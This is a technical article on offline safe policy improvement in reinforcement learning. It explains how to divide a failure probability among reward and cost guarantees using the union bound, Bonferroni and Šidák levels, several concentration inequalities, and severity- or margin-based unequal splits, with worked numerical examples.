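# Dividing the failure probability between reward and cost guarantees in offline policy improvement

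## Offline policy improvement with several guarantees

Offline policy improvement is the task of using records of decisions made under an older rule to find a better rule before anyone uses the new one. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and collects a numerical reward. The agent's decision rule is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each available action in each state. An episode is one complete run, such as one day of insulin injections for a person with diabetes. The log contains the states, actions and rewards of many episodes. In the simplest case, all of them come from the baseline policy, the one already in use. Hospitals and companies work offline because a live trial of a bad policy may hurt patients or lose money.

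Most applications also have costs to keep down. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give each cost function C_i a limit d_i and require the expected total cost per episode to stay within it. Their costs record whether the agent has violated a safety requirement, so users only need to be able to recognise a violation. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, treat a cost as a negative reward and require the new policy to do as well as the baseline on every reward signal. Their medical example shows why one signal is not enough. From the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an algorithm that maximised survival alone learned to recommend vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient states in which clinicians usually gave none. Adding a second signal, which penalised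 treatments that were rare in the data, reduced this number to 93 and 134 in the two policies that departed furthest from the clinicians' practice.

The operator of such a system wants a new policy and a certificate for it. The certificate contains one claim that the policy's expected reward is at least the baseline's, and one claim for each cost that its expected value is within its limit. The margin of a claim is the amount by which the policy satisfies it. For the reward, this is the new policy's expected reward minus the baseline's, and for a cost, it is the limit minus the expected cost. A negative margin means that the claim is false. The true margins are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them from the log.

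### From the log to a release decision

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out a procedure for a single reward claim, which later work has extended to several claims. It first splits the logged episodes, using one fifth for learning and leaving the other four fifths, the safety data, untouched until the end. This is because testing several policies on the same data raises the chance of error. If each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ, an algorithm that tests two policies and returns one that passes can return a bad policy with probability up to 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a bias. Someone who estimates every policy's risk and then picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose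 estimate is too low.

In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) criticize splitting the data because, when effects are small relative to the noise, the two parts often disagree, and a policy that looked certifiable on the learning part fails on the other. Their method uses the whole dataset both to learn a policy and to certify it, by limiting how strongly the choice of policy can depend on the data. It applies to problems with a single decision per person, not to long episodes.

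The learning step produces one candidate policy. Any learning algorithm can be used, but it makes sense to choose one that takes the later test into account. Thomas and colleagues choose the policy with the best predicted reward among those they predict will pass. If they predict that none will pass, they choose the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. This step needs no guarantee of its own, because a candidate that overfits the learning data will probably fail on the safety data. That loses a chance to improve the policy but does no harm.

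Next the algorithm must estimate how the candidate would perform, although the candidate has never acted. Importance weighting makes this possible by reusing the baseline's episodes. Write π for the candidate and π_b for the policy that collected the data. An episode with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T receives the importance weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)].

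Suppose an episode has two decisions, and the baseline chose its actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, while the candidate would choose the same actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The episode's weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.5/0.4) = 2. The candidate would produce this episode twice as often as the baseline, so its reward and costs count double. The average weighted reward over the safety data is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected reward. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight.

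The method has two weaknesses, bias and high variance. If the candidate takes actions that the baseline never took, the log has no episodes to reweight for those actions, and the estimate is too low on average. Underestimating is safe for a reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1 but dangerous for a cost, which can be converted to a reward on the same scale, such as 1 minus the cost, before weighting. Variance is high because the ratios multiply across decisions. A ratio of only 1.2 at each of twenty decisions gives a weight of about 38, so a handful of episodes can dominate the average. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that on Mountain Car, a standard control problem, policies that differed much from the baseline could not be accepted using plain importance weighting. A doubly robust estimator, which adds a learned model of the returns to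 reduce the variance, led to much larger improvements.

An estimate may also overstate a candidate's margin by chance. The test therefore uses a lower confidence bound on each margin, a number that exceeds the true margin with at most a chosen probability. For a cost, this means an upper bound on the cost. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute such a bound on a policy's expected return using episodes generated by other policies. Their companion paper on policy improvement compares three methods: a concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the distribution except its limits; Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed; and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies. In a simulation with a long-tailed distribution and bounds meant to fail 5% of the time, the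 concentration inequality never failed in 100,000 trials. The t-test failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap stayed near 5% throughout.

Strict guarantees can require far more data than approximate ones. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) compared the two on a regression problem with a fairness constraint. The version using Hoeffding's concentration inequality needed around 500,000 data points before it returned a solution more often than not, while the version using approximate bounds needed around 1,500. Most practical work uses approximate bounds.

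In the last step, the algorithm releases the candidate if the bound on every margin is at least zero (statisticians call this an intersection-union test). Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the operator keeps the baseline. The algorithm needs this option because, with too little data, no algorithm could both propose a new policy and honour the guarantee. The option also makes the guarantee easy to satisfy, since an algorithm that always keeps the baseline never releases a bad policy. A useful algorithm must also release good policies reasonably often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same sequence of split, candidate and safety test to language models.

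### A probability over datasets

The failure probability δ is the largest allowed probability, over the random draw of the dataset, that the procedure makes the error named in its guarantee. Another year of logging under the same baseline would have produced different episodes, perhaps a different candidate and perhaps a different decision. A δ of 0.05 does not mean that the released policy has a 5% chance of being bad. As Thomas and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper, a given policy either satisfies its constraints or does not, so the probability that it does is 1 or 0. Berducci and Grosu accordingly treat safety as a property of the algorithm and not of the policy.

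Suppose an algorithm runs on 1,000 independent datasets, keeps the baseline on 900 of them and releases a new policy on 100, of which 50 are bad. Half of its releases are bad, but it has still kept to δ = 0.05 because the guarantee limits bad releases as a share of all datasets. The guarantee also does not limit the chance that a single episode goes badly. It concerns expected values, so a policy whose average cost is well within the limit may still have some episodes with very high cost.

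Satija and colleagues instead state their goal in Bayesian terms. They hold the dataset fixed and treat the environment as uncertain, so "the probability that this policy is safe, given these data" makes sense. This approach requires a prior distribution over environments, which the tests described above do not need.

### One δ for each constraint, or one for all

Thomas and colleagues call their general scheme the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. (The journal version is *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.) Its central idea is to put the constraints on the algorithm. Let D be the dataset, a(D) the policy that algorithm a returns, and g_i a function that is positive when the policy misbehaves in the i-th way. The designer looks for an algorithm that does well on some objective, subject to

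Pr( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ_i, for every i.

"No Solution Found" must count as good behaviour here. The 2017 paper gets the sign wrong by making g_i positive for that output. With that sign, an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" would violate every constraint, yet the same passage calls such an algorithm Seldonian.

The words "for every i" stand outside the probability. Each constraint has its own δ_i and its own promise, and nothing limits directly the probability that at least one of them fails. The joint formulation moves the words inside:

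Pr( g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0 for every i ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Thomas and colleagues explicitly distinguish separate guarantees from a joint one. Their framework can provide a joint guarantee if the user defines a single constraint function that equals 0 if all the requirements hold and 1 otherwise. Both formulations are in current use. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), which concerns agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, takes a list of cost functions and a separate confidence level for each. Cho and colleagues instead bound the probability that any protected outcome falls short.

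The joint failure probability can be much higher than the failure probability of each constraint. Suppose there are five constraints, one on reward and four on costs, each with δ_i = 0.05, and 100 equally likely datasets. On five datasets, the algorithm releases a policy that earns less than the baseline. On five different datasets, it releases one that breaks the first cost limit, and so on for the other three costs, with no overlap. Each constraint fails on 5 datasets in 100, as allowed, but the algorithm releases a bad policy on 25, so the joint failure probability is 0.25. This is the maximum, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If the five failures are independent, the joint failure probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23, and if they always occur on the same datasets, it is 0.05. The per-constraint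 formulation allows all of these values. How close an actual testing procedure comes to 0.25 depends on how it decides whether to release a policy.

Separate levels make sense when the harms differ in kind. A clinic might accept a 10% risk of adopting a treatment policy that is slightly less effective, but only a 1% risk of adopting one that causes more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. A joint level suits an operator who has a single decision to make, whether to release the policy, and for whom the release is a mistake if any claim is false.

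### Two things a certificate can promise

Even with one joint δ, it remains to say which error δ limits. A release guarantee concerns the decision:

Pr( the algorithm releases a policy with at least one negative margin ) ≤ δ.

Simultaneous bounds concern the numbers. The algorithm reports a lower bound L_i on each margin m_i, and promises that all of them are correct together:

Pr( L_i ≤ m_i for every i ) ≥ 1 − δ.

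Cho and colleagues define a safe algorithm by a release guarantee, and their method achieves that guarantee through simultaneous bounds on the policies still under consideration. Their motivating problem is a company that wants to retain more users by texting those most likely to respond, without a large rise in messaging costs.

An algorithm can correctly release a policy and report an incorrect bound on the same dataset. Suppose that a candidate's true margins are 0.10 for reward and 0.02 for its only cost, and that the algorithm releases it with reported lower bounds of 0.03 and 0.04. The release is correct because both true margins are nonnegative, but the bound on the cost margin is wrong because it exceeds the true margin. If an operator relied on that bound to tighten the cost limit by 0.03, the policy would exceed the new limit. An algorithm with valid simultaneous bounds does have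 a release guarantee if it releases a policy only when all the bounds are at least zero. To release a policy with a negative margin, it would need a bound above that margin, which happens with probability at most δ.

### The running example

In this example, the log contains 1,250 episodes, all from the baseline policy. Of these, 250 are used for learning and the other 1,000 are safety data. The candidate policy must pass five tests, one on reward and four on costs, and the total failure probability is δ = 0.05.

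Each safety episode yields one estimate of each margin. If the episode has weight w, reward R and costs C₁ to C₄, the estimate for the reward claim is wR − R, the weighted reward minus the reward the baseline earned, and the estimate for the i-th cost claim is d_i − wC_i. We can choose units so that each of the five estimates has a standard deviation of 1 across episodes. Each average over 1,000 episodes then has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.0316. All five averages use the same episodes and weights, so their errors may well be correlated.

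With this many episodes, the normal approximation is reasonable unless a few weights dominate. The lower bound on a margin is the average minus a critical value times the standard error. For one claim tested alone at level 0.05, the critical value is 1.645, so the algorithm subtracts 0.052 from the average. An average margin of 0.06 would pass, with a lower bound of 0.008, but an average of 0.04 would not.

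## The union bound and the equal split

In the running example, subtracting 0.052 from the average gives a valid bound for one claim tested alone. For five such bounds to be correct together with probability 0.95, each needs a failure probability below 0.05. The simplest rule gives each one 0.05/5 = 0.01, and it is valid however the five estimates depend on each other.

### Adding the failure probabilities

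Let B_i be the event that the lower bound on the i-th margin is wrong, so that L_i > m_i. Let N be the number of wrong bounds on a given dataset. N is a whole number, so the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its expected value. The expected value of N is the sum of the separate probabilities Pr(B_i), because expectations add whether or not the events are related. Together these two facts give the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

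Pr(B₁ or B₂ or … or B_k) ≤ Pr(B₁) + Pr(B₂) + … + Pr(B_k).

The equal Bonferroni split allows each of the k bounds to fail with probability at most δ/k, so the right-hand side is at most δ. Unequal levels also work if they sum to δ.

The proof holds however the five averages depend on each other, which matters because they share episodes and weights. As with the five constraints in the previous section, dependence affects only how often the bounds fail together. The probability that at least one bound fails is 0.05 if they always fail on different datasets and 0.01 if they always fail on the same ones. The equal split always allows for the first case, even when the failures overlap.

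At level 0.01 the critical value is 2.326 instead of 1.645, so the algorithm subtracts 0.074 from each average. A candidate policy with an average margin of 0.06, which passed when its claim was the only one tested, now has a lower bound of −0.014 and fails.

### The split in multi-objective HCPI

Satija and colleagues apply this rule in a method that they call multi-objective HCPI, after the *High Confidence Policy Improvement* procedure that it extends. Let J_i(π) be the candidate's true expected return on the i-th reward signal, Ĵ_i its importance-weighted estimate from the safety data, and c_i(δ) the amount that the chosen inequality subtracts at level δ. With k reward signals, each bound satisfies

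Pr( J_i(π) ≥ Ĵ_i − c_i(δ/k) ) ≥ 1 − δ/k.

The algorithm may return the candidate only if Ĵ_i − c_i(δ/k) ≥ μ_i for every i, where μ_i is the baseline policy's average return in the log.

For the proof, suppose the algorithm returns a policy π that falls short on some signal i, so that J_i(π) < μ_i. The policy passed its i-th test, so μ_i ≤ Ĵ_i − c_i(δ/k). Together, these inequalities give J_i(π) < Ĵ_i − c_i(δ/k), which means the i-th lower bound was wrong. Each bound is wrong with probability at most δ/k, so by the union bound the probability that any of the k bounds is wrong is at most δ. Although the paper states its goal in Bayesian terms, the probability in this argument is over the random draw of the dataset.

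The proof compares the candidate's true return with μ_i, which is itself an estimate, so it does not guarantee that the candidate does at least as well as the baseline. Suppose the baseline's true return is 0.50 but its average in the log is 0.46. A candidate with a true return of 0.48 is worse than the baseline but can still pass, even if every bound is correct. Adding an upper bound on each of the baseline's returns fixes this, but it doubles the number of bounds that must share δ. A better fix is to estimate the difference between the two policies episode by episode, which requires only one bound per claim. The running example does this for reward, and Cho and colleagues do it for every outcome. The problem does not arise for a cost limit that the operator has fixed in advance.

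The proof also requires the candidate policy to be chosen without the safety data. However, the implementation uses the same safety data to test up to ten mixtures of a learned policy and the baseline. Dividing the failure probability only among the reward signals does not account for these multiple tests.

### Width and the number of claims

The width of a bound is the amount it subtracts from the average. How much a split widens the bounds depends on how fast the chosen inequality's failure probability falls as the width increases. If it falls exponentially, cutting the allowed probability fivefold requires only a little extra width. If it falls as the inverse square of the width, the same cut more than doubles the width.

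**Hoeffding.** For n independent values in an interval of length b, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average exceeds its expectation by t or more to exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ/k and solving for t gives the width

b √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ).

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give the same formula for b = 1, with the number of functions under study in place of the number of claims. To keep the same width as for a single claim, n must grow by a factor of ln(k/δ)/ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, this factor is 4.61/3.00 = 1.54 for five claims and 5.83/3.00 = 1.95 for 17 claims (one reward and sixteen costs, a case that Satija and colleagues also tried).

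Under the normal approximation, the width is zσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-episode estimates and z is the critical value at level δ/k. The number of episodes needed for a given width therefore grows with z². Going from one claim to five multiplies it by (2.326/1.645)² = 2.0, and going from one to 17 multiplies it by (2.754/1.645)² = 2.8. These factors are larger than Hoeffding's because the normal bound is tighter to begin with. From one claim to five, z² rises from 2.71 to 5.41, while 2 ln(k/δ), its counterpart in an exponential bound, rises from 5.99 to 9.21. The exponential bound's increase is slightly larger, but its starting value is much larger.

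**Empirical Bernstein.** Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range b, so it gives the same width for steady data as for erratic data. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample standard deviation s. Maurer and Pontil build theirs from two inequalities for values between 0 and 1, each with failure probability δ/2. Write L = ln(2/δ). The first inequality bounds the error of the average if the true standard deviation σ is known:

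error ≤ σ √(2L/n) + L/(3n).

The second bounds σ itself:

σ ≤ s + √(2L/(n − 1)).

Substituting the second into the first produces the product of two square roots, which is at most 2L/(n − 1). Adding the L/(3n) term gives the final width, here for a range of b:

s √(2L/n) + 7bL/(3(n − 1)).

With k claims, L becomes ln(2k/δ). The first term grows with the square root of L and the second grows linearly, so going from one claim to five at fixed n raises the first by 20% and the second by 44%. Both terms depend on L and n almost entirely through the ratio L/n, so n must grow by the same factor to restore either term to its original width. That factor is ln(2k/δ)/ln(2/δ), which is 1.44 for five claims and 1.77 for 17, whatever the variance and range.

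The logarithm contains a 2 because this inequality already splits its own failure probability equally between the average and the standard deviation. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), this inner split lengthens the interval by about 11% for δ = 0.05 and large samples. For five claims at level 0.01 each, the same calculation gives about 7%.

**Cantelli.** Cantelli's inequality assumes only that the average has a known, finite variance v = σ²/n. Let Y be the error of the average, with mean zero. For any u ≥ 0, Markov's inequality applied to (Y + u)² gives Pr(Y ≥ t) ≤ (v + u²)/(t + u)². The best choice is u = v/t, which reduces the right-hand side to v/(v + t²). Setting this equal to δ/k gives the width

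σ √( (k/δ − 1) / n ).

The data must grow by a factor of (k/δ − 1)/(1/δ − 1), which increases linearly with the number of claims k rather than logarithmically. At δ = 0.05, the factor is 99/19 ≈ 5.2 for five claims and 339/19 ≈ 17.8 for 17, slightly more than the number of claims in each case.

The table applies the four formulas to the running example, with 1,000 safety episodes, a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein also need a range, which the table sets to 20. Cho and colleagues' formula gives this value for a single decision when the data-collecting policy chose every action with probability at least 0.1.

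| Method | Width, 1 claim | Width, 5 claims | Width, 17 claims | Data factor, 5 claims | Data factor, 17 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 0.052 | 0.074 | 0.087 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Cantelli (variance known) | 0.138 | 0.315 | 0.582 | 5.2 | 17.8 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.419 | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| Hoeffding | 0.774 | 0.960 | 1.080 | 1.54 | 1.95 |

A method with a small data factor can still need more episodes than another method, so a small factor is no reason to choose it. Hoeffding's factor is lower than the normal approximation's, but for five claims Hoeffding needs about 170 times as many episodes to reach the same width. The ranking of methods by width can also change with the number of claims. Cantelli gives narrower bounds than empirical Bernstein for up to six claims and wider ones from seven on. Cantelli's figures are optimistic because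 they assume that the true variance is known, and an algorithm that substitutes the sample variance loses the guarantee.

Extra claims require even less additional data when a logarithmic bound already covers many other events. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns the reward and m costs while acting in an environment whose transition probabilities it knows. Their intervals must hold for every state, action and time step, so the number of claims, m + 1, is only one of several factors inside the logarithm of a Hoeffding-type bound. With 100 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 time steps, going from one claim to five raises that logarithm from 30.9 to 32.5, which requires 5% more data. Satija and colleagues find an even smaller effect in their second method, which estimates a model of the environment. Its error bound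 grows "almost imperceptibly" with the number of rewards because the logarithm already contains a term that doubles with each additional state. In both cases, the extra claims have little effect because the bounds are already very wide.

### Student's t with ten episodes

The normal critical value treats the standard deviation as known. Student's t corrects for estimating it, assuming the data are normal. With 1,000 episodes the correction is negligible (2.330 instead of 2.326 at level 0.01). With ten episodes it is large, and it grows as the level falls because the t distribution has heavier tails than the normal. The critical value for ten episodes is 1.833 for one claim, 2.821 for five and 3.585 for 17. Five claims therefore widen the bound by 54%, compared with 41% under the normal approximation, and 17 claims widen it by 96% instead of 67%.

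The data factors hardly differ, however. To match the width that one claim has with ten episodes, five claims need 20 episodes and 17 claims need 27, so the factors are 2.0 and 2.7. Additional episodes reduce the width by both shrinking the standard error and lowering the critical value.

Satija and colleagues ran experiments on datasets as small as ten episodes and had to set some of those episodes aside for learning. If five episodes remained for the test, the critical value would be 2.132 for one claim and 3.747 for five claims, an increase of 76%.

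The empirical Bernstein bound is almost useless with ten safety episodes. At a level of 0.05 per claim, its second term alone is 0.96 times the range, so even a perfect score in every episode would give a lower bound of only 0.04 times the range.

### Heavy-tailed weights

The table's range of 20 is realistic only for a single decision. If an episode has twenty decisions and each can double the weight, the largest possible weight is about a million. Episodes with such weights are so rare that the log may contain none, but the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds still depend on the largest possible weight. Hoeffding's width is proportional to b/√n, where b is the range, while the range affects empirical Bernstein's width only through a term proportional to b/n.

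In their paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues measured the consequences using 100,000 episodes of a simplified Mountain Car problem, each with at most twenty decisions. The importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, and the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and empirical Bernstein gave −129,703. Neither bound is informative, because the true value lies between 0 and 1.

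Their own inequality gave 0.154. It replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c and applies empirical Bernstein to the truncated values, whose range is c. Truncation cannot raise the expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the true one. The threshold should be low enough to shorten the range without removing too much of the return, and the best value here was about 100. It must not depend on the data used for the bound, so the method chooses it on one twentieth of the episodes and computes the bound on the rest.

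Suppose this were one of five claims, each at level 0.01. The empirical Bernstein bound would drop to about −186,000, while the truncated bound would drop from 0.154 to no lower than 0.138. Splitting δ five ways therefore lowers the bound by at most 0.016 if the inequality suits the data, whereas an unsuitable inequality lowers it by more than 100,000 with or without a split. For long episodes, an operator should choose the inequality before deciding how to split δ.

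### Choosing the t-test

Satija and colleagues tried both the truncated inequality, with c = 0.5, and Student's t-test. They found that the truncated inequality gave "very conservative" policies and used the t-test in all their experiments. Their choice of c may partly explain this result. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a bound based on values truncated at 0.5 can never exceed 0.5, so it cannot certify any candidate against a baseline that earns more than 0.5. Thomas and colleagues, working with returns on that scale, required c to be at least 1. Still, the small samples alone would have made any bound of this type very wide.

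The t-test is not strictly valid here because it treats the average as normally distributed. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is technically false and that the failure rate could in theory exceed δ, but they consider this unlikely in practice. In their companion paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on one false but reasonable assumption, and they place the t-test in this class.

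Experiments by Satija and colleagues offer some support for their view. On 100 random grid worlds with two reward signals and δ = 0.1, the t-test version kept its failure rate below 0.1 for datasets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 episodes. But an algorithm that usually keeps the baseline policy will also have a low failure rate, so the result is weak evidence that the individual bounds were accurate.

The direction of the error depends on which tail is long. A nonnegative reward multiplied by a weight has a long upper tail. Samples that miss the rare large values average too low, so the lower bound tends to be conservative, as in the simulations of Thomas and colleagues. But the running example estimates a cost margin by d_i − wC_i, so a rare large weight lowers the estimate, and a sample that misses such episodes makes the policy look safer than it is.

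The effect can be severe. Suppose a cost has a limit of 0.55 and the candidate's true expected cost is 0.60, so the claim that it meets the limit is false. Ordinary episodes account for 0.50 of this cost, and their weighted costs have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 0.10 comes from a rare kind of episode, which occurs once in 1,000 under the baseline and has a weight of 100 and a cost of 1. A sample of 1,000 episodes contains none of these with probability 0.37. The estimated cost is then about 0.50, and the sample standard deviation does not reflect the missing episodes. At level 0.05, the test wrongly passes the claim on about 34% of datasets. A five-way split lowers the level to 0.01, but the test still wrongly passes the claim on about 29%.

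Weighting 1 minus the cost, as the previous section suggested, fixes this case. The rare episodes then contribute 100 × 0 = 0, so the estimate is about 0.40 whether or not they appear in the sample. That is below the required 0.45, so the claim will almost always fail, as it should.

Milder skewness also causes a larger relative error in the failure probability when a test's level is smaller. With 1,000 episodes and estimates with a skewness of −2 (a moderately long lower tail), the standard first-order correction for skewness puts the true failure probability of a single test at about 5.7% instead of 5%. If the 5% is split equally among five claims, each has a failure probability of about 1.33% instead of 1%, and these sum to 6.7%. For 17 claims the sum is 7.6%. The error grows because the split pushes each test further into the tail, where the normal approximation is least accurate.

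Fan, Hall and Yao worked out how fast the number of tests can grow with the sample size in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?* Their application was genetics, where thousands of tests may share a few dozen samples. With normal or Student's t critical values, the joint error rate stays accurate in large samples if the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. With the bootstrap, the square root replaces the cube root, under stronger assumptions about the data. These results are asymptotic, so they give only a rough guide to any one case. For five claims and 1,000 episodes, the logarithm (1.6) is well below the cube root (10), which suggests the error rate would be accurate. Accuracy looks doubtful for seventeen claims and ten episodes, where the logarithm (2.8) exceeds the cube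 root (2.2).

### What independence would save

The union bound allows for the worst possible dependence, so one might hope to gain a good deal by assuming that the estimates are independent. If k independent bounds each fail with probability a, at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − a)^k. Setting this equal to δ gives the Šidák level:

a = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k).

For five claims and δ = 0.05, the Šidák level is 0.01021 instead of 0.01. The critical value falls from 2.326 to 2.319, and the running example's width falls from 0.0736 to 0.0733. An operator would save fewer than seven episodes in every 1,000. The gain stays small with more claims, because at δ = 0.05 the Šidák level exceeds δ/k by at most 2.6% for any k.

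The saving is small because the union bound overcounts only when several bounds fail on the same dataset, and independent rare failures seldom coincide. If five independent bounds each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one fails is 0.0490, close to the union bound's 0.05. The saving is substantial only when the bounds tend to fail together.

The Šidák level is also not always valid when estimates are dependent. Fan and colleagues extend their results from independent tests to tests with a suitable form of positive dependence, and use the Bonferroni level for general dependence. Reward and cost estimates may well be negatively dependent. A large weight on an episode with both high reward and high cost raises the estimated reward margin and lowers the estimated cost margin, so chance variation in that weight can make either claim wrong but rarely both.

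A similar question remains open for repeated policy improvement. The policy improvement paper originally bounded the probability of a bad policy over k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, uses the union bound to correct this to kδ, and notes that the slightly smaller 1 − (1 − δ)^k is unproven because the rounds share training data. The equal split is the sensible default when nothing is known about the dependence, because the smaller bound would improve on it so little.

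## Unequal splits

The union bound requires only that the levels sum to δ, so an operator can give some claims a larger share than others. The operator might give a smaller share to a claim about a grave harm, because certifying a policy that causes grave harm is worse than certifying one that causes mild harm. A claim with a wide margin can also pass with a very small share, which leaves more of δ for a claim that is close to its limit.

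### Shares set by severity

Suppose one of the four costs in the running example measures dangerously low blood sugar. The operator might assign a failure probability of 0.002 to the claim about that cost, 0.006 to each of the other three cost claims and 0.03 to the reward claim, for a total of 0.05. The critical value for the blood-sugar claim rises from 2.326 under the equal split to 2.878, and the width of its bound rises from 0.074 to 0.091. Restoring the old width would take 53% more episodes, which is a small increase for a fivefold cut in the claim's failure probability.

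Robertson and Jaki (2025), in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*, note that the designers of a medical trial can weight hypotheses by importance. A more important hypothesis gets a larger share of the allowed error probability, which makes the effect easier to detect. In a safety test, the most serious claim should instead get a smaller share, because the operator worries most about passing it by mistake.

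### Shares set by margin

The second reason leads to an exact rule. Suppose the per-episode estimates for claim i are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_i. The average of n of them then exceeds the true margin m_i by t or more with probability at most exp(−nt²/(2σ_i²)). Setting this equal to the claim's share δ_i and solving for t gives the width of the bound:

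σ_i √( 2 ln(1/δ_i) / n ).

If the average equals the true margin, the claim passes when m_i is at least this width. Solving for δ_i gives

δ_i ≥ exp( −n m_i² / (2σ_i²) ).

The right-hand side is the smallest share with which claim i can pass. A split that passes every claim therefore exists exactly when

exp( −n m₁² / (2σ₁²) ) + … + exp( −n m_k² / (2σ_k²) ) ≤ δ.

If the smallest shares the claims need add up to at most δ, the operator can give each claim that share and divide the rest in any way. Otherwise, every split gives at least one claim less than it needs.

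The smallest share a claim needs falls very quickly as its margin grows. In the running example, with 1,000 episodes and σ_i = 1, a margin of 0.08 needs a share of 0.041 and a margin of 0.12 needs only 0.00075. One claim at 0.08 and four at 0.12 need 0.044 in total, so some split succeeds. The equal split fails because it requires every margin to be at least 0.096.

Under the normal approximation, the smallest share of δ with which a claim passes is its p-value, so some split passes every claim if and only if the p-values sum to at most δ. Suppose two claims have estimates 1.80 and 3.5 standard errors inside their limits, and δ = 0.05. The equal split tests each at 0.025, where the critical value is 1.96, so the first claim fails. With shares of 0.045 and 0.005, the critical values are 1.695 and 2.576, and both claims pass. The p-values are 0.036 and 0.0002, so many other splits would also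 work. The sub-Gaussian bound is stricter. Under it, the first claim would fail even with all of δ, because the bound subtracts 2.45 standard errors at that level.

An unequal split can also pass the candidate from the previous section that failed under the equal split because one claim had an average margin of 0.06. Giving that claim a share of 0.04 raises its lower bound to 0.005. The other four claims then get 0.0025 each and need averages of at least 0.089, up from 0.074 under the equal split. If a second claim also had an average of 0.06, no split would work, because the two p-values alone would sum to 0.058, which exceeds the total of 0.05.

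The gain from an unequal split is bounded because the claim closest to its limit can receive at most δ. With five claims, this lowers its critical value from 2.326 to 1.645 at best, which halves the number of episodes it needs. When all the claims are the same number of standard errors from their limits, the equal split is already best.

Severity and margin conflict when a grave claim is also the closest to its limit, because it should get a small share of δ but needs a larger one to pass. The operator can then cap each claim's share based on severity and use the margins only to divide δ within those caps. If the claim at 1.80 standard errors concerned a grave harm and had a cap of 0.01, it would fail, and the operator should keep the baseline policy.

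### Fixing the shares before the test

The condition above shows when a successful split exists, but the operator may not search for one in the safety data and then report simultaneous bounds. The union bound needs each bound to fail with probability at most δ_i, and this holds only if δ_i does not depend on the data that the bound uses. Suppose two claims have equal true margins and independent estimates. An operator who wants to report an impressive bound looks at the averages and gives 0.049 to the claim with the higher one and 0.001 to the other. Because the true margins are equal, the higher average is also the one with the larger upward error. At least one bound is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.951², or about 0.096, almost twice the δ of 0.05. (A release guarantee under the all-pass rule is more forgiving, as the next section explains.)

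The algorithm can safely use the learning data to set the shares, because they are then fixed before it uses the safety data and the union bound applies as usual. Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, prove this for shares estimated on one part of a dataset and used in tests on the other part. Poor estimates of the margins therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee, but they can make the algorithm reject good policies.

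Suppose two independent claims have true margins of 2.5 and 4 standard errors of the safety average. With an equal split, both pass with probability 0.69. Shares of 0.04 and 0.01 raise this to 0.74 if the claim closer to its limit gets the larger share, but lower it to 0.56 if the other claim does. The running example has only 250 learning episodes, so the learning averages have twice the standard error of the safety averages. As a result, the two claims appear in the wrong order about 30% of the time. The table shows the probability that both claims pass when the algorithm gives the larger share to whichever claim looks closer to its limit.

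| Shares | Order right | Order wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 0.03 and 0.02 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.698 |
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.737 | 0.562 | 0.685 |

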